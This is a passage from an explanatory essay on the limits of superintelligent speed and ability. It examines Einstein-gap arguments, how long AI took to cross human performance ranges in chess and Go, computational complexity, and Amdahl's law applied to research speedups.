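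Yudkowsky's essay also argues that minds could be far more capable than Einstein's, because evolution shaped human brains for hunting and arguing over food, and they do physics very inefficiently. If an important insight takes no more than five minutes, a person awake 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them in a month. Yudkowsky admits that people can't work this efficiently. The five minutes cover only the end of a successful search, and most of a solver's steps may lead to dead ends, so his figure describes a mind that never takes a wrong turn. It is a reason to think much faster solving is possible, but not that a slightly better brain would achieve it.

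### Problems that have defeated everyone else

According to a related argument, a small lead in ability should matter a great deal in theoretical physics and mathematics because other people have already solved the easy problems. The remaining problems have defeated the ablest people so far, so a physicist slightly below that level contributes almost nothing, while one slightly above it can solve problem after problem. By contrast, someone twice as strong as his neighbour can fetch the same amount of water in half the time, however strong anyone else is. On this view, a machine a little abler than Einstein would outproduce him by as much as he outproduced ordinary physicists.

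That last step doesn't follow. Consider a hypothetical field that has solved every problem up to difficulty 100 and has 20 open problems in each unit of difficulty above that. Physicists with an ability of 100 solve none of the open problems, a physicist at 101 solves 20, and a machine at 102, given the same list, solves 40. The first extra unit of ability raises the total from 0 to 20, but the second only doubles it. Every further unit would multiply the total by a large factor only if the number of open problems grew by that factor at each level of difficulty, and nobody knows whether it does. The argument is also about which problems people can solve, not how long they take, so it provides no time ratio to extrapolate.

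*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* applies similar reasoning to machines. Many predictions of a sudden jump in AI ability depend on a machine that improves its own design. The post argues that a jump could happen without this, since Einstein far surpassed other physicists without redesigning his brain or needing three times as much training as an ordinary physics professor. It suggests that doubling the computation used to train an AI model is a larger change than the difference between a person 5.4 standard deviations above average and one 6.4 above, but might still not turn the equivalent of a great physics professor into the equivalent of Einstein. If so, either abilities begin to build on one another near the level of genius, or brains gain more from a small improvement than today's AI models do.

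This reasoning requires Einstein's lead in intelligence to have been small. One reader of the post explains why it might have been. On a bell curve, the most intelligent person is usually only slightly ahead of the next. Among a billion people, the expected lead is about a sixth of a standard deviation, or 2.5 IQ points. But test makers design IQ scores to fit a bell curve, and far too few people are six standard deviations above the mean to check whether the underlying ability follows one. The same reader doubts that it does. If Einstein's lead was large, his achievements are no evidence that small leads have large effects. Luck and timing also helped his career, which makes the relation between intelligence and achievement even harder to measure.

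Another reader objects that, at any level of ability, whoever is slightly ahead of everybody else will make whatever discoveries are available. For example, if a disease killed so many able people that the whole population's ability shifted down by one standard deviation, the next generation would still have famous physicists, some of whom would otherwise have managed restaurants. Physics would probably advance more slowly, but the gap between the leaders and everyone else might look much the same.

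The post also gives a reason to doubt its own conclusion. The basic human brain may be capable of everything Einstein did, but evolution held most people back because unusually reflective people had fewer children. Einstein may have had fewer of these restraints. A reader suggests a milder version, in which there was little selection for abstract reasoning and a few people's brains are well tuned for it by chance. AI developers already tune their models for abstract reasoning, so a small adjustment would be unlikely to produce a comparable leap. The post answers that Einstein was also far ahead of other people who must have had few restraints.

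The blogger Scott Alexander considers a similar idea in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs a few operations a second. People may do chess or arithmetic in a similarly roundabout way, and prodigies may be able to use more of their brains' underlying computing power. Alexander himself objects that people also differ widely at driving, even though it relies on abilities that brains have had for a long time, such as recognizing objects and moving around them.

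### Repairing a machine and designing one

Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes the inference from similar brains more directly. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. An inventor whose car is still slower than all of them might conclude that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon match the fastest. But a slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which someone can fix in an afternoon. Getting from the first car that exceeded two miles an hour to the fast rocket cars took about two centuries of design. Likewise, the ablest people may have better-working copies of the same brain rather than a better design.

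Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. The number people carry depends on how fast the mutations appear and how strongly selection acts against them. If many of them impair thinking, people will differ in intelligence whether or not a better brain is easy to design. Grace allows that the differences would be more informative if the harm from one mutation were closely related to the difficulty of making one improvement.

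A simplified calculation shows what her explanation would mean above the human range. If harmful mutations cause all the differences in ability, each does equal damage, and people carry 100 of them on average, chance alone would give the number of mutations a standard deviation of 10, the square root of 100. Someone three standard deviations above average in ability would carry 70. Repairing all 70 would produce a brain ten standard deviations above average, the most that repair could achieve.

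If people carried 10,000 mutations on average, the same calculation would put the limit at 100 standard deviations. Alexander reports that Stephen Hsu arrived at the same figure for the limit of a certain kind of genetic engineering. Both estimates assume that the benefits of repairs keep adding up far beyond anything observed. They also apply to human brains, and a machine with a different design has different faults, most of which its developers may already have found.

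Grace gives the extreme example of a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. She notes that AI passed the level of a dead brain long ago without quickly reaching that of a living one. One reader replied that a dead brain lacks the most important feature of a living one, its electrical activity. Grace agreed, and said that able and less able brains must also differ in important ways that are not visible in their overall structure.

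The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of an existing design. Grace thought it would be strange if a field that attracts so much effort had a good design but only broken copies of it.

### How wide the human range is

AI Impacts concludes that the range of human ability is wide compared with the range below it. It argues that on most tasks some people can do nothing at all, and others are spread over the whole distance up to the world champion. This conflicts with Wechsler's narrow range for simple abilities only if performance on hard tasks depends on those abilities in a simple way. AI Impacts does not try to estimate how far ability can extend above the best humans.

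Alexander tries to reconcile this breadth with the similarity of human brains by imagining a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level and continued at the same rate, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's. Alexander also sees bad news here, because if evolution lifted humans so far above chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works.

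The scores are invented, but real measurements leave the sizes of the gaps just as unclear. Alexander cites a measure of brain size relative to body size that gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2).

People often argue, circularly, that the human range is wide because hardly anyone could have discovered general relativity or could settle a famous open problem in mathematics. Such problems are famous because only the very best people have solved them, or because nobody has, so almost everyone would fail at them however narrow the range was. Similarly, if an official sets a high-jump bar at the world record, nearly every jumper fails, including one whose personal best is a centimetre lower.

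The circularity also undermines the opposite argument, since a test that only Einstein passes can't show that a little more intelligence brings enormous rewards. It is fairer to compare people across a whole field. Many people can contribute nothing to mathematical research, which suggests that the work requires a minimum ability that lies within the human range. There may or may not be further thresholds above the best humans. People can't easily check, because they might not recognize a problem that lies beyond one.

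### How long machines took to cross it

If the human range is narrow, developers who bring a machine up to the level of a weak human should soon have one that beats everybody. AI Impacts has compared this prediction with the record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when the first complete chess program apparently played like a beginner, at about 800 Elo. It ends in 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the highest human rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) does the same for Go, and AI Impacts (2020) gives times for three other tasks:

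| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

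The starting dates are uncertain. The rating for 1957, for example, comes from a graph whose source AI Impacts could not find.

Other records look more like Yudkowsky's picture. Alexander notes that as late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional Go player in a fair game. Six months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. In late 2024, many people still doubted that language models could reason. In July 2025, two systems built on them reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On some recent benchmarks, AI scores have gone from near zero to near the top within months. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude models went from just below a skilled researcher's result to far above it in eleven months.

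Both the slow and the fast cases are weak evidence about the width of the human range, because calendar time depends on how much effort and hardware developers had. According to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a few amateurs wrote the early Go programs, and growing numbers of people began working on them full time only around 1990. The page also gives a doubling time of two years for processor power. At that rate, processor power grew more than 20-million-fold over the 49 years of chess progress. If hardware had produced the whole gain of about 2,100 points, each doubling would have added about 86 points, close to the 93 that a doubling of thinking time gives human players in slow games. Better programs also contributed, so the gain from each hardware doubling was lower.

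A developer who buys a thousand times as much hardware gets ten doublings at once, and may make in months the progress that took others decades. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* emphasizes how much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware. It played at about 2200 Elo with the least hardware reported and at well over 3000 with the most, a difference roughly as large as that between an amateur and a professional. Extra hardware doesn't always help so much, though. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs because their methods couldn't make good use of the power.

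Solving time also depends on when the count begins. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, went from random moves to playing better than any human within hours. But it came 60 years after the first complete chess program, and its developers could draw on all the research of those years.

A benchmark score may rise quickly because of how its problems were chosen. Suppose an AI system gains one level of ability a year and solves every problem at or below its level. On a test with problems spread evenly over twenty levels, its score takes twenty years to go from zero to 100 percent. If all the problems lie within half a level of one another, the same rise takes six months. Benchmark designers often choose problems that current models can't solve, so the published scores start near zero and cover the whole rise.

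The idea of a machine crossing the human range assumes that the machine has a single level of ability. Alexander gives the example of self-driving cars, which in 2017 had better reflexes than any driver but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. A machine's average can therefore stay within the human range for years when hardly any of its separate abilities are in that range. Alexander was surprised that the average falls there so often. One of his readers replied that people only hold contests with machines at tasks where both sides have a chance, and not at tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

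Chess allows a rough check on the claim that gains accelerate near the level of genius. From 1957 to 2006, the best programs gained about 43 rating points a year. From 2006 to 2020, when they were already better than any human, they rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year. The pace seems not to have changed much as they passed the world champions. However, chess is a narrow skill, and chess programs didn't design their successors. The rating gains also don't show how solving times changed.

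### Two curves through the same points

Even perfect data about people would not prove the fourth step of the argument, which requires extending a curve past its last data point. The table below gives three invented curves for how fast people solve a certain kind of problem, with the average person's speed set at 1. On the first, speed doubles with each standard deviation of ability. On the second, each standard deviation adds 7/3. The third begins by doubling but levels off toward a ceiling of 100. Its formula is 100 × 2ˣ / (99 + 2ˣ), where *x* is the number of standard deviations above average.

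| SDs above average | Doubling | Straight line | Doubling with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 24 | 91 |

The first two curves agree at the average and at three standard deviations, but at ten the exponential one gives a speed over 40 times as high. Careful measurements of people in between could distinguish them, since they differ at one standard deviation. The first and third are much harder to tell apart, because up to three standard deviations they never differ by more than 7 percent, far less than one person's working time ordinarily varies. At ten standard deviations they differ by a factor of 11.

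Measured differences in work output are much smaller than the differences in any of these curves. In complex jobs, workers one standard deviation above average in ability produce about 24 percent more than average workers. A worker ten standard deviations above average would produce about 8.6 times the average if that gain compounded with each standard deviation, or 3.4 times if each added the same amount. Both figures are far below the ratio of 168 between a week and an hour. But the steepest differences could lie in problems that those jobs don't include, or above the ability range of the workers studied.

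A standard deviation is also an odd unit for a machine, because it measures how much people differ. On a bell curve, only about one person in 10²³ would be ten standard deviations above average, so nobody could calibrate a test at that level. Its size also depends on which group is measured. If physicists vary less than the general population, a machine one standard deviation above Einstein is closer to him when the standard deviation is that of physicists.

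Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares two ways of extending a human scale upward. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A tenfold increase might make a model's human equivalent 20 times as rare, or it might add about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. These descriptions differ more at higher levels, where the same increase in rarity corresponds to fewer standard deviations. Going from one person in 1,000 to one in 20,000 is a gain of 0.8 standard deviations, while going from one in a million to one in 20 million is a gain of only 0.6. Redwood Research prefers standard deviations, arguing that rank understates gains at and beyond the upper end of the human range. Data on people can't confirm this, because it is a judgment about how machines will improve.

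For some abilities, the scale of standard deviations has an upper limit. Der and Deary's four-choice task took the average 30-year-old just over half a second, so someone ten standard deviations faster would have to press the button 181 milliseconds before the digit appeared. A computer that responded in a millionth of a second would be about half a million times as fast as the average person, but only 7.5 standard deviations above average.

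## What greater speed or ability could not hurry

Few people doubt that machines could think faster than we do, since a computer can respond half a million times as fast as a person, but people disagree about whether machines could also think better. A patient enough person could eventually do whatever a superintelligence did if it differed from us only in speed, but one that also thought better would solve some problems that the person never could. Both kinds would still be limited by problems whose solving time grows too steeply with size, and by events in the world that thinking can't speed up.

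### Whether a better mind is only a faster one

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that people can think anything a machine can, subject only to limits of speed and memory, and that technology can equalize both. He relies on a result, going back to the mathematician Alan Turing, that a machine with a few suitable elementary operations can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch applies this result to people because he takes all thinking to be computation.

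Reproducing a brain's activity by hand would show how large those limits are. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Using the lower estimate, a person doing one operation every five seconds would need about 160 million years to reproduce one second of another brain's activity. Reproducing an hour would take about 40 times the age of the universe. Writing down one number for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would fill 86 million pages, at a thousand numbers a page.

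The argument from universal computation also applies to animals that nobody considers our equals. In *Genius dogs*, a post to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) agreed that an ordinary person with enough scrap paper could run any program, so a person who was fast enough could act as a superintelligence by running the right one. He then explained, half-jokingly, how twenty poodles could simulate the brain of a human genius. A trainer teaches them to answer coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which is enough to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine. A computer runs fast copies of their brains and, because some dogs will get bored, takes the majority's answer at each step.

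If the recipe worked, the poodles would solve physics problems without any poodle understanding physics. A person who followed a superintelligence's program line by line would likewise solve problems without understanding them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes a hypothetical ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to study human civilization, and points out that any understanding would end up in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Dogs, people and computers could all carry out any computation in this sense, so that ability can't explain why people do physics and dogs don't.

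Deutsch's second argument applies to people but not to dogs. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all thinkers create understanding in fundamentally the same way, by guessing explanations and criticizing the guesses. Even if he is right, one thinker may need a thousand guesses to reach an explanation that another reaches in ten. In the formula *T = N / v*, that is a difference in *N*.

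He also expects the technology that speeds up machines to speed up human thought, as writing already has. Hutter had considered this possibility and thought the artificial part of such an enhanced brain would come to do most of the thinking, until the biological part was superfluous. A commenter in the forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* adds that people can't wipe and reload their brains as they can a computer, so some built-in features may permanently constrain human thought.

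The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought speed was the less important kind of superiority. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he called a mind that merely thinks fast "weakly" superhuman and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a sped-up human mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. The obvious answer is no, but it rests on intuition and shows at most that speed isn't enough for dogs. People may have crossed a threshold that dogs haven't, as Deutsch believes.

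Deutsch's own account of prehistory suggests that time isn't always enough for people either. He argues that our ancestors could innovate for hundreds of thousands of years but hardly ever did, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If such a society had run a thousand times as fast, it would have gone through a thousand years of stagnation in one year. Vinge similarly expected that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. A human mind running a million times as fast would live through those years in about a day.

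### More thought about the same information

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. In his example, if a simulated world and its intelligent inhabitants both ran a thousand times as fast, the inhabitants would not notice and would make the same decisions as before.

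If the inhabitants ran faster but their world did not, they would have more time to think between observations and should make better decisions. They would also get less new information for each hour of thought. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information, though he is less sure of this than of the limit on how much information a mind of fixed speed can use.

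Some tasks also have a best possible performance. In tic-tac-toe, nobody can outplay a person who knows an optimal strategy, so players who know one can differ only in speed. Chess has an optimal strategy too, but calculating it would take far more computation than anyone could ever perform. Hutter favours a general measure of intelligence based on average performance across all possible environments, with simpler ones counting for more. This measure also has a maximum, reached by an ideal agent that no real computer could run. He doubts that people are close to this maximum but says he can't rule it out. In his view, humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and there is no good reason to expect that humans are as intelligent as anything can be.

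He does not think the line between speed and intelligence is sharp. Many programs give better answers the longer they run, so faster hardware lets them give better answers before a deadline. An observer who saw only the answers could not tell whether the program had a better method or more time.

### Problems that outgrow faster hardware

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, estimates how fast a machine could think on present hardware. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If the work of one nerve impulse took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The estimate covers what is physically possible and leaves out any improvement in the quality of the thinking.

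On some problems, even that much speed would hardly help. Suppose someone wants to know which weights in a collection add up to exactly a given total. Every extra weight doubles the number of combinations. If a machine can check all the combinations of 50 weights in a day, one 1,000 times as fast can check those of 60, and one 10,000 times as fast can check those of 63.

The benefit of speed therefore depends on how the work grows. The table shows the largest problem a machine could solve in a fixed time, if it could originally solve one of size 50:

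| Work needed for size *n* grows as | Original machine | 1,000 times as fast | 1,000,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 50 | 50,000 | 50,000,000 |
| *n*² | 50 | 1,581 | 50,000 |
| *n*³ | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 60 | 70 |

A better method can save far more time than faster hardware. With 50 weights, a solver can divide them into two groups of 25, list the roughly 33 million possible subtotals in each group, sort both lists, and look for a pair, one from each list, that adds up to the right total. This takes a few billion steps at most, while checking every combination takes about a million billion. A computer can easily store the tens of millions of numbers this requires, but a person would need an enormous supply of paper. Here, more memory lets a solver use a method that saves more time than a thousandfold increase in speed.

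The writer Ramez Naam argued that steep growth of this kind makes a sudden leap in machine intelligence unlikely. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites his observation that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, yet modelling molecules is still hard. The essay replies that proofs that a problem is hard usually concern finding the exact best answer in the worst case, and that people rarely need either.

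Its main example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Even twenty cities allow about 60 million billion routes. Yet programs have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 one had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. A solver can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot that sees poorly can find its way around.

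In other cases, such as guessing an encryption key, a nearly correct answer is worthless. A key of 128 binary digits has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all, and in the same time a machine a thousand times as fast could only get through the values of a key ten digits longer. But the essay also describes how the US National Security Agency gets encrypted information without guessing keys, by intercepting computers in the mail, stealing keys and tapping cables. A far more capable spy might therefore be much better at getting the message, even if they were no better at guessing the key.

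Forecasts are limited by missing information as well as by computation. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would then extend the useful forecast by about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Thinking longer about the old measurements wouldn't recover the detail they lack.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them. It cites a forecasting tournament in which the best participants predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, despite having no special expertise on most of the questions. But in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people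 at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. The tournament shows that most forecasters could improve, but it does not show how much the best ones could.

### Waiting on the world

Einstein presented the final equations of general relativity in November 1915. They predict how much the sun bends passing starlight, but astronomers did not get convincing measurements until a total solar eclipse in May 1919. A mind a thousand times as fast as Einstein's would have had to wait for the same eclipse.

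The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how much such delays matter when only part of a job gets faster. If *p* is the share of the original time that someone can speed up, and *s* is the factor by which they speed it up, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

*S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)*

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 of them spent thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. If a machine thinks 1,000 times as fast, the 80 days shrink to about two hours, but the 20 days remain. The whole project becomes about five times as fast, and even faster thinking could not push it past that limit. Faster thinking alone could cut a job from a week to an hour only if thinking took up at least 99.4 percent of the week.

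Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argued that we should ask how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. Experiments on cells and animals take time because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Particle physicists are short of accelerator data, and more intelligence can't replace it. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and habits slow people down, and physics sets limits. Amodei still expected AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, even unlimited thinking speed would give that tenfold acceleration only if the work that kept its old pace had taken up at most a tenth of the original time.

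Amodei also thought that intelligence would loosen many of these limits over time, for instance by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now need live animals to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the organizations that have to use a new technology. They compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories as long as owners only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around electricity and changed how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect progress to be slow in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because developers can't safely learn by trial and error.

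*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes one such delay. The US drug regulator held its key meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice. Governments could shorten a notice period, but some delays improve the decision. The paper quotes Robert F. Kennedy's view that the US government would probably have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

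Even so, they think advanced AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Even on conservative assumptions about AI progress, they expect total effort to grow about ten-million-fold in the decade after machines match human researchers. To allow for delays from physical experiments and equipment, they raise the required growth to about 10,000-fold. That figure is a guess, but the projected growth is a thousand times larger.

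They also argue that slow fields need not slow overall progress. Medicine and particle physics could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly. That may be true of human knowledge as a whole, but it would do little to help a patient waiting for a drug.

The size of the margin depends on the formula that turns effort into progress. In the main formula, multiplying research effort by 100 makes progress about 30 times as fast, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Ten million times as much effort would make progress nearly 180,000 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula that assumes extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. The same increase in effort then raises productivity growth from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year, which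 is only about 13 times as fast. They acknowledge that a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clearly supported, especially if ideas also become harder to find. Both formulas give the same result for a small increase in today's research effort, so it is hard to tell from present experience which is right.

Another footnote treats thought and physical resources as separate ingredients of research and gives thought a weight of 70 percent, based on its share of spending. With a thousand times as much thought and no more equipment, progress becomes about 38 times as fast. Applying Amdahl's law to a project that is 70 percent thinking gives a speedup of only 3.3 times. The results differ because in the footnote's formula extra thought can make up for missing experiments without limit, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the project needs the same experiments however good the thinking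 is.

### When only the coding gets faster

Parts of a job other than thinking and waiting can also speed up unequally. Suppose AI tools let a software team write 2.8 times as much code a week, but the team puts out only 30 percent more releases. A developer who writes code faster still has to decide what to build, find out whether it works, and persuade people to use it.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the work behind each release was coding. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 30 percent rise in releases would imply that coding had been about 36 percent of that work. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only 56 percent.

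The calculation assumes that the extra code is the same work done sooner, which may be wrong. The developers might instead write more code for each release, or start projects they never finish. The share of work that AI speeds up could also grow, because a system that could review and test code reliably, as well as write it, would remove some of the remaining delay.

### Whether an abler mind needs fewer experiments

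A mind that only thinks faster has to wait for the same experiments as everyone else, but one that also chooses experiments better might need fewer of them. If the machine in the 100-day project also cut the 20 days of waiting to two, the project would go 48 times as fast instead of five times as fast.

Suppose a chemist knows that exactly one of 1,000 ingredients is contaminated, and that a test takes a week. Testing them one after another takes about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. If the test also works on mixtures, she can test half of the remaining ingredients together each time and find the contaminated one in ten weeks. She can also number the ingredients in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit, each containing every ingredient whose number has a 1 in that position. Testing all ten mixtures at once then identifies the contaminated ingredient in one week, because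 the mixtures that test positive show which digits of its number are 1.

Faster thinking alone would have saved almost none of those ten years. Even the best experimental design could not shorten the week that each test takes, or reliably identify one of 1,000 ingredients with fewer than ten yes-or-no results. Only prior knowledge could reduce that number. If old records narrowed the search to eight ingredients, three tests would be enough.

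Vinge thought that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution could, because they can imagine the consequences of an action and reject it without acting, while natural selection has to try out each change on living animals. He expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed to outpace us in the same way.

Computation has already replaced much of the laboratory work of finding protein structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one, though they note that experiments also reveal properties its predictions leave out. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades, so much of the slow work was done before it was built. Fields without such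 data may not allow the same shortcut.

Drug trials are harder to shorten, because patients vary. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because so many drugs barely work, and that better drugs would get through trials faster. But if doctors want to know whether a drug is still safe after five years, they have to wait five years even if the trial is smaller, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the later harm.

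MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machines could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful experiments, but they have no measurements of how much waiting this would save. Researchers could measure it by giving solvers of different ability the same unfamiliar system, such as a simulated chemistry with invented rules, and unlimited time to think. They would then count how many experiments each solver needed before it could correctly predict new results.

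If each new generation of AI models needed far fewer experiments than the last, greater ability would be replacing laboratory time. If the number of experiments levelled off, the researchers could compare it with the theoretical minimum, which they can calculate for simple systems, as with the ten tests. A number well above the minimum would mean that a more capable solver could still save time. Real laboratories would be a harder test, because samples spoil, equipment breaks, and an experiment that looks decisive on paper may have to be repeated.
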